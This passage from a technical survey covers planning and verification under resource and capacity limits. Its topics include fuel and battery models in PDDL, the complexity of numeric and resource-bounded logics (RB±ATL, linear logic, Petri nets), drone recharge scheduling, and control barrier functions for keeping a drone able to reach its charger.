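(:durative-action drive
  :parameters (?v ?from ?to)
  :duration (= ?duration (travel-time ?from ?to))
  :condition (and (at start (at ?v ?from))
                  (at start (road ?from ?to))
                  (over all (>= (level ?v) 0)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (at ?v ?from)))
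               (at end (at ?v ?to))
               (decrease (level ?v) (* #t (rate ?v)))))
```

The symbol `#t` stands for the time since the action began, so the vehicle uses fuel at a constant rate. The fuel level must stay at or above zero throughout the drive.

The two versions can differ on which trips are possible. Suppose a drive takes 3 hours and uses 2 units an hour, while solar panels supply 1 unit an hour. A vehicle that sets off with 4 units loses 1 unit an hour overall and arrives with 1. The first version rules out this trip because it requires all 6 units at the start.

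The extra realism makes planning harder. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that whether a plan exists is undecidable in general for systems that mix jumps with continuous change. Even without continuous change, planning with durations is EXPSPACE-complete if time advances in whole steps and undecidable if actions can start at any instant.

### Why unlimited numbers are a problem

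Planning with numeric variables can be undecidable even without durations. Malte Helmert proved this in 2002 by showing that a planner could be made to run computer programs. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) summarises the argument, which uses abacus programs. These keep whole numbers in a few registers and can only add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero.

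Each line of such a program translates into one or two actions:

- "Line 5: add 1 to register A and go to line 6" becomes an action that requires the fact "at line 5", increases A by 1 and replaces that fact with "at line 6".
- "Line 6: if A is zero, go to line 9; otherwise subtract 1 and go to line 7" becomes two actions. One requires A to be zero, and the other requires it to be at least 1.

The goal is to reach the line where the program stops, so a plan exists exactly when the program eventually stops. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Two registers are enough to simulate any computer, so planning is undecidable even with only two numbers that have no upper limit.

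*Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* notes that the problem remains undecidable even if no condition compares one variable with another. With two numeric variables, a single true-or-false fact makes the problem undecidable. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that the problem is decidable with two numeric variables and no such facts if each action adds fixed amounts. Their algorithm divides the possible pairs of levels into finitely many regions and follows whole arithmetic progressions of levels at once. With three numeric variables, the problem is undecidable again.

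Helmert's construction needs actions that require a register to be exactly zero. A vehicle usually needs only enough fuel. If every condition and goal requires only a minimum level, and every action changes the levels by fixed amounts, planning is decidable, though it can still take exponential memory when there are many stores.

#### How a capacity helps

A capacity and a fixed step size limit the planner to finitely many states, as in the expanded graphs described earlier. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so a planner that searches all the states either finds a plan or proves that none exists.

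The fixed step size matters as much as the capacity in keeping the number of possible levels finite. If an action could halve the level, even a battery with a capacity of 10 units would have infinitely many possible levels. Bouyer and colleagues used such fractional levels to encode the values of two unlimited counters in a store of capacity 5.

Gigante and Scala's *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* (2023) classifies both planning with bounded numbers and planning with only true-or-false facts as PSPACE-complete, although the second is much easier in practice. A program can therefore translate a bounded numeric problem into true-or-false facts and pass it to an ordinary planner.

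Bonassi, Percassi and Scala, in *Towards Practical Classical Planning Compilations of Numeric Planning*, compared ways to translate numeric planning problems into classical ones. The simplest uses one fact for each level, or 501 facts for a battery with levels from 0 to 500. Writing the level in binary takes 10 facts, including one for the sign, but each action must then carry out binary addition. In both translations, an action that takes a number out of range sets an overflow flag, which blocks every later action and the goal. If the range ends at the battery's capacity, this enforces a strict upper bound. With extra rules to simplify the addition, the binary version let the classical planner LAMA match or beat leading numeric planners on some problems that involve little arithmetic.

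If the modeller has not given limits, a program can sometimes infer them. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a tool that starts from the initial value of each number and widens its range until no action can take it outside. For example, if a vehicle starts with a full tank of 10 units and each drive requires and uses 3 units, the tool finds a range from 0 to 10. The vehicle can have only 10, 7, 4 or 1 units, so the range includes every possible value but is wider than necessary.

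### Limited fuel in transport problems

Planning can be hard even when the amounts are tiny. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) studied test problems from the 1998 and 2000 planning competitions in which vehicles deliver parcels on a road network.

| Question | Unlimited fuel | Limited fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a plan? | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a plan with at most k actions? | NP-complete | NP-complete |

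With unlimited fuel, the planner can mark every road that some vehicle can reach and use, then check that marked roads connect each parcel to its destination. Limits on how many parcels a vehicle can carry do not change any entry in the table. A vehicle that can carry only one parcel has to make more trips, but that does not matter if fuel is unlimited and the plan can be any length.

To show that limited fuel makes the problem hard, Helmert used the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a route can visit every place on a map exactly once. Fuel in these benchmarks belongs to the places, and Helmert gave each place enough for one departure. One vehicle starts with a parcel for every other place. It cannot leave any place twice, so it can deliver everything only if the map has a Hamiltonian path from the vehicle's starting point.

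The argument also works with fuel in a tank. If every road uses 1 unit, a vehicle that starts with n − 1 units can visit n places only if it never visits the same place twice. Refuelling can remove this difficulty, because a vehicle that can deliver any parcel and get back to its depot on one tank can make a separate trip for each parcel.

### When the order of activities is uncertain

A planner chooses actions, while a scheduler decides when to carry them out. Schedulers often leave exact times open so that the agent can cope with delays. The agent may then fill and empty a reservoir in several orders, and the schedule is safe only if every order keeps the level within bounds.

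Umbrico and colleagues, in line with a 2003 treatment of reservoirs by Philippe Laborie, check this by bounding the level at each event. Some changes must have happened by the time of the event, some must come later, and the order of the rest is open. The bounds are

- highest level = starting level + changes that must have happened + refills whose order is open
- lowest level = starting level + changes that must have happened − uses whose order is open.

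If both bounds stay within the store's limits at every event, every order that the schedule allows is safe.

Suppose a rover's battery has a capacity of 10 units and starts at 5. A survey uses 3 units, a transmission uses 4, and a recharge adds 4. The rover can recharge at any time, but it must finish the survey before transmitting the data. The solid arrow shows this rule, and the dotted line shows another that the scheduler will add.

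```
survey (−3) ───► transmit (−4)
                    ▲
recharge (+4) ······┘
```

The table gives the lowest and highest possible level just after each activity.

| Activity | Without the added rule | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Transmission | −2 to 2 | 2 |
| Recharge | 2 to 9 | 6 to 9 |

Without the added rule, the rover could survey and transmit before recharging, which would use 7 units when the battery holds only 5. The rule requires the rover to recharge before transmitting, which keeps the battery level between 0 and 10. The rover can still survey either before or after recharging.

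These bounds can be too cautious. Suppose a robot always charges 4 units before a task that uses 4, and may take a photograph before, between or after them. The lower bound on the battery level at the time of the photograph subtracts the 4 units for the task but doesn't add the 4 from the charge, even though the charge always comes first. In 2002, Nicola Muscettola showed how to find the tightest bounds by turning the ordering rules into a network and calculating the maximum flow through it.

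### How a planner can miss an overflow

Umbrico and colleagues assume that levels change only when an activity starts or ends. Many planners have the same restriction, so the modeller must choose between the two moments. Fox and Long recommended subtracting everything an action uses at its start and adding everything a refill supplies at its end. The recorded level is then never higher than the real one, so any action that has enough energy in the model also has enough in reality.

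Cushing and Smith warn in *The Perils of Discrete Resource Models* that this method can fail to enforce a capacity. The recorded level is only a lower bound on the real level, so the real level can exceed the capacity while the recorded level stays below it.

For example, a battery with a capacity of 10 units is at 8 when a 4-hour refill and a 4-hour task start together. The refill adds 1 unit an hour, and the task uses 5 units, all in the last hour. The table shows the level the battery would reach if nothing stopped it from overfilling, along with two simplified records.

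| Time | Real level | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 hours | 11 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A planner that checks only the lower bound computes a level of at most 8 and accepts the plan, although the battery overfills after 2 hours. The mistake also matters for a saturating battery, which stays at 10 during the third hour, wastes 1 unit and ends at 6. The computed lower bound of 7 is then too high, so the planner may schedule a task that the battery cannot power.

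Cushing and Smith recommend also tracking an upper bound, by adding refills at their start and subtracting uses at their end. In the example, this bound immediately jumps to 12, so the planner rejects the plan. The planner can instead run the task before the refill, which takes the level from 8 to 3 and then to 7.

Alternatively, the model can track the free space in the battery, much like the imaginary second store of Fahrenberg and colleagues. The battery starts with 2 units of free space and the refill needs 4, so the planner again rejects the plan. For a store with a fixed capacity, the two remedies are equivalent. But when the model tracks free space, every condition requires "at least" some amount, which can help a planner estimate how far it is from the goal.

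#### When the simple method is safe

One record is enough if the agent never fills and empties the store at the same time, and each action only adds or only subtracts. It is also enough if every refill sets the level to capacity and nothing else changes the level during the refill. The `refuel` action above, for instance, cannot overfill the tank.

Other models are easy to get wrong. Cushing and Smith found that a recharge action in the PDDL 2.1 specification could run twice in a row and take the battery over capacity without breaking any condition. PDDL 2.1 checks an action's final conditions before applying its final effects, so a refill action cannot test the level it produces. The modeller has to test in advance whether the refill will fit, or add a check on the level to later actions and the goal.

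#### Rough plans and exact schedules

The two-sided method rejects some plans that would work. If the task in the example used its 5 units in the first hour, it could safely run alongside the refill, but the upper bound would still jump to 12. Splitting each action into smaller steps makes the bounds more accurate but also makes the model larger.

Cushing and Smith suggest finding a rough plan first and then adjusting its timing with a detailed model. In their example, an ageing planetary rover's recharge would supply twice as much energy as its battery can hold, so the rover has to dig during the recharge to use up the excess. If the rough model tracks charge in steps of half the battery's capacity, only one plan works. A scheduler can then use the detailed model to find all the other times at which digging could start. This problem can be solved quickly if the scheduler keeps the original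 plan's dependencies between actions, but it is NP-complete if the scheduler may rearrange them.

The planner UPMurphi rounds time and every continuous quantity in the model to fixed steps, then explores the resulting states. Its developers used it to plan how a planetary rover should run its engine while saving energy and obeying safety limits. A level could leave its bounds between two steps, so UPMurphi's plans still need checking against the continuous model.

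### When recharging takes time

Recharging also delays everything that comes after it. *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (Kumar, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a drone that makes a batch of deliveries from one depot. Each trip has a known duration and energy use, and some have deadlines. The drone can recharge between trips, and each unit of energy takes one unit of time to charge.

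Suppose the battery is empty. Trip A takes 1 minute and needs 10 minutes of charging, while trip B takes 2 minutes and needs 1 minute of charging. The drone completes the trips after 11 and 14 minutes if A goes first, and after 3 and 14 minutes if B does. The usual rule of doing the shortest job first therefore gives the worse average completion time.

Kumar and colleagues consider four aims: a low average completion time, an early finish for the whole batch, a small maximum delay past a deadline, and few late jobs. They combine these with four assumptions about how duration and energy use are related, and with two charging rules. Partial recharging lets the drone stop charging at any level, while complete recharging requires it to fill the battery each time. The table shows how many of the 16 combinations of aim and assumption have a polynomial-time algorithm under each rule, with and without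 a fixed setup time for every recharge.

| Charging rule | Setup time | Polynomial | NP-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | No | 14 | 2 |
| Complete | No | 4 | 12 |
| Partial | Yes | 4 | 12 |
| Complete | Yes | 4 | 12 |

#### Partial recharging

Without a setup time, the drone should charge only as much as it still needs for the next trip. The batch then finishes at the same time whatever the order of the trips, and taking them in order of deadline minimises the largest delay.

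The two hard cases arise when duration and energy use are unrelated and the aim is either a low average completion time or few late jobs. For the average, the difficulty comes entirely from the battery's initial charge. If the battery starts empty, each trip effectively takes its duration plus its charging time, and the drone should do the trips with the shortest totals first. If the battery starts with some charge, the scheduler has to choose which trips will use that charge.

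Kumar and colleagues give a fast approximate algorithm for this choice:

1. Sort the trips by duration plus energy use.
2. Starting from the front of the list, take trips until the next one would need a recharge.
3. Do these trips first, in order of duration.
4. Do the rest in their sorted order, charging only as needed.

The average completion time is at most twice the best possible. The trips in the first group run in their best order without recharging, so their completion times add up to no more than they do in the best schedule. Each trip in the second group finishes no later than the trip in the same position in the best schedule. Each group therefore contributes at most the best schedule's total completion time.

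The algorithm can come close to this limit. Suppose a full battery holds 100 units, one trip takes 1 minute and uses 100 units, and another takes 99 minutes and uses 1 unit. The algorithm does the long trip first, and the drone completes the trips after 99 and 101 minutes. In the other order, it completes them after 1 and 101 minutes, so the algorithm's average completion time is almost twice as long.

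It did much better in tests. Across 1,860 random sets of 6 to 16 jobs, the average completion time was between 1% and 2% above the optimum, and the worst case was 18% above. The next table compares it with two simpler rules on other artificial jobs, showing the mean excess over the best possible average completion time. The "bursty" sets alternate short jobs that use a lot of energy with long jobs that use little.

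| Jobs | New algorithm | Shortest duration first | Shortest duration plus charging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Warehouse | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Bursty | 1.7% | 37% | 15% |

For ordinary deliveries, sorting by duration plus charging time is nearly as good as the new algorithm, so the algorithm is mainly useful when short jobs can use a lot of energy. On jobs that Kumar and colleagues built from measurements of the current drawn by wireless sensors, all three rules were optimal because longer jobs also used more energy.

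#### Complete recharging and setup times

If every recharge must fill the battery, the total charging time depends on which trips come after the last recharge. Suppose a full battery holds 10 units and three trips use 6, 5 and 4. The drone should do the 5-unit trip first, recharge 5 units and finish with the other two, which use exactly 10. If it starts with the 6-unit trip, it recharges 6 units and ends with 1 unit left. Minimizing charging time therefore means choosing trips for after the last recharge that use as much of a full battery as possible, which is a form of the subset-sum problem.

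A second algorithm finishes the batch in at most 5/4 of the shortest possible time. In tests, its time was never more than 6.4% above the optimum, but it was not clearly better than a simple rule that fills the last group with the most demanding trips that fit. It did better than the rule in 207 cases, worse in 45 and equally well in 720.

Complete recharging lengthened the best schedule by up to 18% for bursty jobs and not at all for the delivery and warehouse jobs. The extra time is not all wasted, because it leaves energy in the battery for the next batch. The model assumes a constant charging rate, but real batteries charge more slowly as they fill, so complete recharging could lengthen schedules by more than these figures suggest.

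A fixed setup time, such as the time a drone needs to land and connect to the charger, changes the best strategy. Suppose two trips each take 1 minute and use 1 unit of energy. The battery starts empty and can hold 2 units, and each recharge takes 3 minutes of setup plus 1 minute per unit. Charging separately for each trip completes the trips after 5 and 10 minutes, while charging both units at once completes them after 6 and 7 minutes.

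The scheduler now has to decide which trips share a recharge. If all trips use the same amount of energy, it can still find the best schedule in polynomial time. The other 24 combinations are strongly NP-hard, meaning they remain hard even when all the numbers are small, so even a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is unlikely to exist.

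## Logics that count what agents use up

A planning language represents a level as a number that actions raise and lower. A logic can represent a store without numbers if its proofs use up their premises. In ordinary logic, A implies "A and A", so the premise "the battery has one unit of charge" could justify any number of moves. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, requires a proof to use each premise exactly once, so a premise behaves like a resource that the agent uses up.

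### A battery made of tokens

In linear logic, A ⊗ B means that A and B are both present, and A ⊸ B means that one can give up A to get B. Saranlı and Pfenning, in *Using Constrained Intuitionistic Linear Logic for Hybrid Robotic Planning Problems* (2007), write each action in the form A ⊸ B, where A is the action's conditions and B is its results. They keep the actions in a separate list, along with permanent facts such as an object's colour, and a proof may use anything on this list any number of times. Only the premises that describe the current situation are single-use.

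Suppose a robot's battery has a capacity of 2 and each move uses 1 unit. Two tokens represent the battery, and each is either "full" or "empty". The robot can go from P to Q and from Q to R, where there is a charger. Its actions are

- move from P to Q: at(P) ⊗ full ⊸ at(Q) ⊗ empty
- move from Q to R: at(Q) ⊗ full ⊸ at(R) ⊗ empty
- charge at R: at(R) ⊗ empty ⊸ at(R) ⊗ full.

Each action puts back as many battery tokens as it takes, so there are always two. The battery level is the number of full tokens. It cannot exceed 2, even though no action mentions the capacity, because the charger needs an empty token to fill. If the modeller wrote the charger as at(R) ⊸ at(R) ⊗ full, each use would add a full token and the robot could charge without limit.

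To derive a plan, write "X, Y ⇒ G" if the premises X and Y, each used once, yield the goal G. The proof needs four rules:

- A simple premise yields itself.
- If one set of premises yields A and another yields B, the two sets together yield A ⊗ B.
- A proof may split the premise A ⊗ B into the separate premises A and B.
- If one set of premises yields A, and a second set together with B yields G, then both sets and the action A ⊸ B yield G.

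The robot starts at P with a full battery and has to reach R. The three-line proof leaves out the reusable actions.

1. at(R), empty, empty ⇒ at(R) ⊗ empty ⊗ empty. This follows from the first two rules.
2. at(Q), full, empty ⇒ at(R) ⊗ empty ⊗ empty. The move from Q to R takes at(Q) and the full token and supplies at(R) and an empty one, which gives the premises of line 1.
3. at(P), full, full ⇒ at(R) ⊗ empty ⊗ empty. The move from P to Q takes at(P) and one full token and supplies at(Q) and an empty one, which gives the premises of line 2.

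Line 3 is the planning problem. A proof-search program starts there and works back to line 1. The actions it uses on the way are the plan, which is to move to Q and then to R. After these moves both tokens are empty, so no proof can include another move before the robot charges.

The goal must account for both battery tokens because the proof has to use every resource. If only the robot's position matters, the modeller can write the goal as at(R) ⊗ ⊤, where ⊤ absorbs whatever is left over.

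Tokens are a bulky way to write large numbers. A battery with a capacity of 500 needs 500 tokens, and an action that uses 30 units needs 30 full tokens on one side and 30 empty ones on the other.

### Capacity in a Petri net

The same battery can be drawn as a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold tokens and transitions move them. Each transition takes a fixed number of tokens from some places and adds a fixed number to others. It can occur only if the places it takes from hold enough tokens.

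```
            move
  (full) ─────────► (empty)
     ▲                 │
     └───── charge ◄───┘
```

A place in a Petri net normally has no upper limit. To limit a place to K tokens, the modeller adds a partner place whose tokens represent the free space, like the imaginary second store of Fahrenberg and colleagues. The partner starts with K minus the number of tokens in the first place. A transition that would overfill the first place cannot occur, because it would have to remove more tokens from the partner than the partner holds.

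Linear logic and Petri nets are closely related. *Linear Planning Logic* (Kortik and Saranli, 2014) cites earlier work that uses Petri nets to give linear logic its meaning, and separate work that uses them to plan assembly jobs and robot tasks.

### Linear logic on a six-legged robot

Masseron, Tollu and Vauzeilles showed in 1993 that one can plan by searching for a proof in linear logic. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) notes that such proofs can also describe plans that repeat steps or branch depending on what happens.

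Saranlı and Pfenning wanted to include physical quantities, which tokens handle badly. They added conditions on real numbers to the logic and tested the idea on paper with a robot that stacks blocks without toppling them. When the robot places a block on a tower, the action creates a "check" token that carries the mass and centre of mass of the new load. A second rule passes this token down the tower one block at a time. At each block, the load's centre of mass must lie between the left and right edges of the block's top. If it does, the rule adds that block to the load, and a load of mass m centred at x and a block of mass m′ centred at x′ have their joint centre at

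(mx + m′x′)/(m + m′).

The robot can build on the new block only after the token has reached the table.

A proof could carry a battery level in the same way, as one number with a condition attached, though Saranlı and Pfenning's blocks example involves no battery. In 2007 they had no efficient program to search for proofs, but DYROLL, a European Union project to develop this logic for agile robots, later produced one, according to CORDIS's *Final Activity Report Summary* on the project.

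Proof search is slow partly because of the second rule above. To prove A ⊗ B, a program has to divide its premises between the proofs of A and B, and n premises can be divided in 2ⁿ ways. Kortik and Saranli's program postpones the choice. It proves one part of the goal, using whichever premises it needs, and passes the rest on to the next part.

Kortik and Saranli ran the result on RHex, a physical six-legged robot with a camera. Six coloured landmarks stood around RHex, and it had to tag two of them and finish at the second. It could walk along rough paths, run along smooth ones, and turn on the spot to look for the next landmark. The program took 90 seconds on a desktop computer to find a plan of 14 actions: six searches, three walks, three runs and two taggings. RHex carried out the plan.

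The experiment did not account for unexpected events, and the logical model did not include RHex's battery. If each walk or run had used one token from a battery of capacity 2, the plan would have needed two recharging stops.

If a program treats a large battery's 500 full tokens as different objects, it can find the same move in 500 ways. *LinGraph* (Kortik and Saranli, 2017) presents a planner that avoids many of these duplicate proofs, which helps most when there are many objects or robots.

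### Can a group guarantee its goal?

RHex's plan didn't depend on any other agent. When several agents act at once, a group may want to know what it can achieve whatever the others do. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express such questions. Its resource-bounded versions can also express questions about how much of a resource the group needs.

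Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, study a version called RB±ATL. The ± indicates that actions may either produce resources or use them up. Here is a formula for two robots, r₁ and r₂, that share a battery pack:

⟨⟨{r₁, r₂}⁸⟩⟩ (¬collision U delivered).

The double brackets contain the group and its starting supply, ¬ means "not", and U means "until". The formula means that, starting with 8 units of charge, robots 1 and 2 can make sure the parcel is delivered, with no collision before then, whatever anyone else does. With several resources, the 8 becomes a list with one amount for each.

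The robots' total use so far, minus anything they have produced, must never exceed 8 units, so they cannot run a deficit and make up for it later. The logic adds up the use of the whole group, which suits a shared battery but not two robots with a 4-unit battery each. It would allow one robot to make a trip that uses 6 units, even though neither robot's own battery holds enough.

Two other assumptions affect how the formulas apply to real machines. Agents outside the group use no resources when they act, so a pursuer never runs out of energy. Every agent can also stay idle without using resources, whereas a real robot uses some power while it waits.

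A formula can contain other formulas with their own resource bounds. *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two agents have 100 units of energy to bring one of them to a position where it can stay in orbit forever without using any more. Until then, they must always be able to abort the mission without using energy. The inner formulas, for staying in orbit and for aborting, have a bound of zero, however much of the 100 units remains.

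### Loops that gain resources

Model checking means checking whether a formula is true in a given model. This is hard for RB±ATL mainly because a group of agents may have to repeat a loop many times to collect enough of a resource.

Alechina, Logan and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract example, which can be pictured as two robots at a locked gate. Robot 1 can burn a can of fuel in a generator, adding 2 units of charge to their battery pack. Then either robot 2 uses 1 unit to fetch another can, which returns them to the starting situation, or robot 1 uses 5 units to open the gate. To open the gate alone, robot 1 must start with one can and 3 units of charge, but with robot 2's help it can start with one can and an empty pack. Each cycle of burning and fetching adds 1 unit, so after three cycles the pack holds 3 units, and burning the next can raises it to the 5 needed for the gate.

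The algorithm explores possible sequences of actions and records the resources left after each. To find out whether the group can reach a goal, it does the following at every step:

1. It abandons the sequence if the group could not reach the goal from here even with unlimited resources.
2. It checks whether the sequence has visited the same state before. If no resource has increased since then, the loop achieved nothing, and the algorithm abandons the sequence.
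3. If some resources have increased since an earlier visit and none has decreased, it sets those that increased to infinity, because the group could repeat the loop as often as it liked.
4. If the group has not reached its goal, it tries each joint action that the group can afford. An action works only if the group can still succeed after every possible response by the other agents.

The table follows the two robots from an empty pack.

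| Action | Charge | Cans | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | – |
| Burn a can | 2 | 0 | finds that the gate costs too much |
| Fetch a can | 1 | 1 | sees a gain of 1 unit since the start and sets charge to ∞ |
| Burn a can | ∞ | 0 | finds that the robots can afford the gate |
| Open the gate | ∞ | 0 | reports success |

When a goal must hold forever, such as avoiding collisions, a loop that loses no resource now counts as a success, because the group can repeat it forever. A loop that loses some of one resource and gains nothing counts as a failure.

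With two or more resources, a loop may gain one and lose another, so neither test applies. The search still ends because amounts are non-negative whole numbers. Any endless sequence of visits to one state must therefore include two where the agent has at least as much of every resource at the later visit as at the earlier one. This is not guaranteed for the fractional levels in the kinetic battery model, so Boker and colleagues needed a different argument.

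A storage limit invalidates step 3. If the pack can hold only 4 units, the robots can never open the gate, but the algorithm would still set the charge to infinity and report success. With a capacity limit, a program can search the finite expanded graph instead of setting charges to infinity.

### What a storage limit changes

How much difference a capacity makes depends on how the group can obtain resources.

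If actions only use resources up, the levels never rise, so a capacity has no effect once the group starts acting. Alechina, Logan and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. Its running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the model times |φ|ʳ, where |φ| is the length of the formula and r is the number of resources. Amounts in the formula are written in tally marks, so a bound of 500 counts as 500 symbols.

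The logic PRB-ATL allows agents to produce resources but puts a fixed bound on the total amount of each resource in the system. This bound is close to a capacity for the whole team. *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) proves that model checking for PRB-ATL is EXPTIME-complete.

Without any limit on production, the problem is much harder. Alechina, Logan and colleagues prove that RB±ATL is decidable but EXPSPACE-hard. Their hardness proof represents a Petri net as a single agent whose resources are the net's tokens. For each transition, the agent first gives up the tokens that the transition takes and then collects the ones it adds. A final action leads to the goal and requires a chosen number of tokens in each place. The agent can therefore reach the goal exactly when the net can collect at least those numbers of tokens, and deciding whether a net can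 do so is already EXPSPACE-hard.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues then found that RB±ATL is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means the worst case takes doubly exponential time. *Strategic Reasoning with a Bounded Number of Resources* confirms this result and adds that RB±ATL*, an extension with more complex goals, has the same complexity.

The problem is easier with fewer agents and fewer resources. It is in EXPTIME when the number of resources is fixed, and in PSPACE when there is only one. With one agent and any number of resources, it is EXPSPACE-complete. Belardinelli and Demri (2019), in *Resource-bounded ATL*, found that with one agent and one resource, tracking the resource does not increase the complexity.

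Giving every store a capacity lowers the complexity of the general problem from 2EXPTIME to EXPTIME. A program can run the ordinary ATL algorithm on the expanded graph in time polynomial in the graph's size. For a single agent, the complexity falls from EXPSPACE to PSPACE, because the program can explore the graph without storing all of it.

#### Ignoring runs that end early

A restricted form of the logic RAL, a close relative of RB±ATL, is undecidable when production is unlimited. Agents in this logic are not guaranteed an idle action, so a group can get stuck for lack of resources, and only infinite runs count when evaluating a strategy. A strategy that always exhausts the battery has no infinite runs and therefore satisfies any goal, which is the opposite of what a robot's designer wants. Alechina, Logan and colleagues prove that the logic becomes decidable if runs that end early also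 count, so that running out before reaching the goal is a failure.

A capacity also makes this logic decidable, even if it still ignores runs that end early, because the expanded graph is finite.

#### A resource that only runs down

Alechina and Logan (2018), in *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, assume that every action uses at least 1 unit of some resource that nobody can produce, such as time, the charge in a non-rechargeable battery, or a satellite's propellant. Agents can no longer idle without using any of it. An agent that starts with 50 units can take at most 50 actions, so the search never has to go beyond 50 steps. The problem is then in PSPACE if the bounds are written in tally marks, even if the agents can produce unlimited amounts of other resources. The logic gives each agent its own supply, so it can describe robots with separate batteries.

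The assumption that a resource only runs down also helps when agents cannot observe everything. ATL is undecidable, even without resources, for three or more agents that see only part of the situation but remember all they have seen. It becomes decidable if the agents use a resource that only runs down. A limit on battery capacity does not make it decidable, because the agents can recharge and continue forever.

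| Rule for resources | Complexity of model checking | With a capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only use them up | polynomial for a fixed number of resources, with amounts in tally marks | no change |
| Fixed total in the system | EXPTIME-complete | already limited |
| Unlimited production, RB±ATL | 2EXPTIME-complete | in EXPTIME |
| Unlimited production, restricted RAL, endless runs only | undecidable | decidable |
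| One resource only runs down | PSPACE, with amounts in tally marks | no change for that resource |

All these logics check whether a given supply is enough, but a designer may want to compute the supply needed. In *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL*, Alechina, Demri and Logan replace the amounts in a formula with unknowns and give an algorithm that finds suitable values. This version is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so in terms of complexity class, finding the amounts is no harder than checking them.

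### A drone rescue on a fixed budget

A strategy in RB±ATL can depend on everything that has happened so far, which may make it too complicated for a person to follow. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a logic in which strategies must be short lists of if-then rules. A number k limits the complexity of the rules, and a budget b limits the total resources the group's actions can use. Nothing refills the budget, so it corresponds to a drone's battery charge at take-off, and the battery's capacity matters only before the flight.

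Statements in this logic can be partly true. For example, a position might be safe to degree 0.8. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1.

If k and b are fixed, there are few enough possible rule lists to try them all, so model checking is in P. If the limits are part of the input, model checking is NP-complete for formulas with one group and a simple true-or-false goal, and Δ₂ᵖ-complete for formulas in general. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. If rules can refer to past events, the problem is in PSPACE. As with the tally marks above, these results measure k and b by their value, not their number of digits.

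The test case is a drone that must carry an object to a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it. Both move on a 4-by-4 grid. Moving right uses 3 units of energy, climbing uses 2 and staying put uses 1. The carrier has a budget of 5 and may use two rules, while the pursuer has a budget of 4 and one rule. The carrier must reach the zone without letting the pursuer come within half the grid's width of it.

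The program found a strategy in which the carrier either moves right or climbs, depending on how far away the pursuer is. One step of each uses exactly 5 units, so the carrier arrives without enough energy to stay put for another step. The exact condition is unclear, because in the formula the carrier moves right when the pursuer is at least 0.5 away, but in the accompanying explanation it moves right when the pursuer is too close.

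The program also fixed the pursuer's strategy, a single rule that makes the pursuer descend when the carrier is at least 0.5 away. The example therefore shows how the method works but is weak evidence that the carrier could escape any pursuer.

In nearly 1,000 other trials, the program gave the same answers as an established program for a similar logic without budgets. The program's running time grew with the number of agents and the complexity of the rules, but the size of the budget made little difference. For rules that refer to past events, Aruta and colleagues limited the search to five steps ahead because longer searches were noticeably slow.

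Aruta and colleagues ran all these tests on a laptop, with no real drones. The work on RB±ATL and related logics consists of proofs and algorithms, and uses robots and satellites only as examples. RHex physically carried out a plan from a linear-logic prover, but the plan did not account for the robot's battery.

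## Robots that share chargers or carry materials

Planning languages and logics divide time into separate actions. A drone in flight has no such pauses, and its controller chooses a new speed and direction many times a second. To protect the battery at that pace, the controller can track a single number:

surplus = charge left − reserve − charge needed to reach the charger.

While the surplus is at or above zero, the drone can get home with its reserve intact. The reserve plus the energy needed for the trip home is a continuous counterpart of the minimum safe level in a consumption MDP. The controller lets the drone perform its task while the surplus is large and overrides the task as the surplus nears zero.

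### The energy rule for one robot

Engineers derive such rules from control barrier functions. A control barrier function h is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe, and the robot must always have some command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for a fixed positive number α. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h always fell at the fastest permitted rate, it would equal h(0)e^(−αt), which never drops below zero. A robot that always obeys the condition therefore stays safe.

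Suppose a drone flies at up to V metres a second and uses at most P units of charge a second. From a distance d, the flight home takes d/V seconds and uses at most Pd/V units. With charge b and reserve R, the surplus is

h = b − R − Pd/V.

Let p be the rate at which the drone is using charge now, and s the speed at which it is moving away from the charger, which is negative when it approaches. Then dh/dt = −p − Ps/V, and the condition becomes

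s ≤ (αh − p)V/P.

The table shows the result for V = 10, P = 1 and α = 0.1 when the drone uses charge at its highest rate.

| Surplus h | Limit on s | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | fly in any direction |
| 10 | 0 | circle the charger but not move away |
| 5 | −5 | approach at 5 metres a second or more |
| 0 | −10 | fly straight home at full speed |

The drone can always satisfy the limit, because even the strictest limit requires only that it fly towards the charger at full speed. The controller picks whichever allowed command is closest to the one the task called for. Finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve again at every instant.

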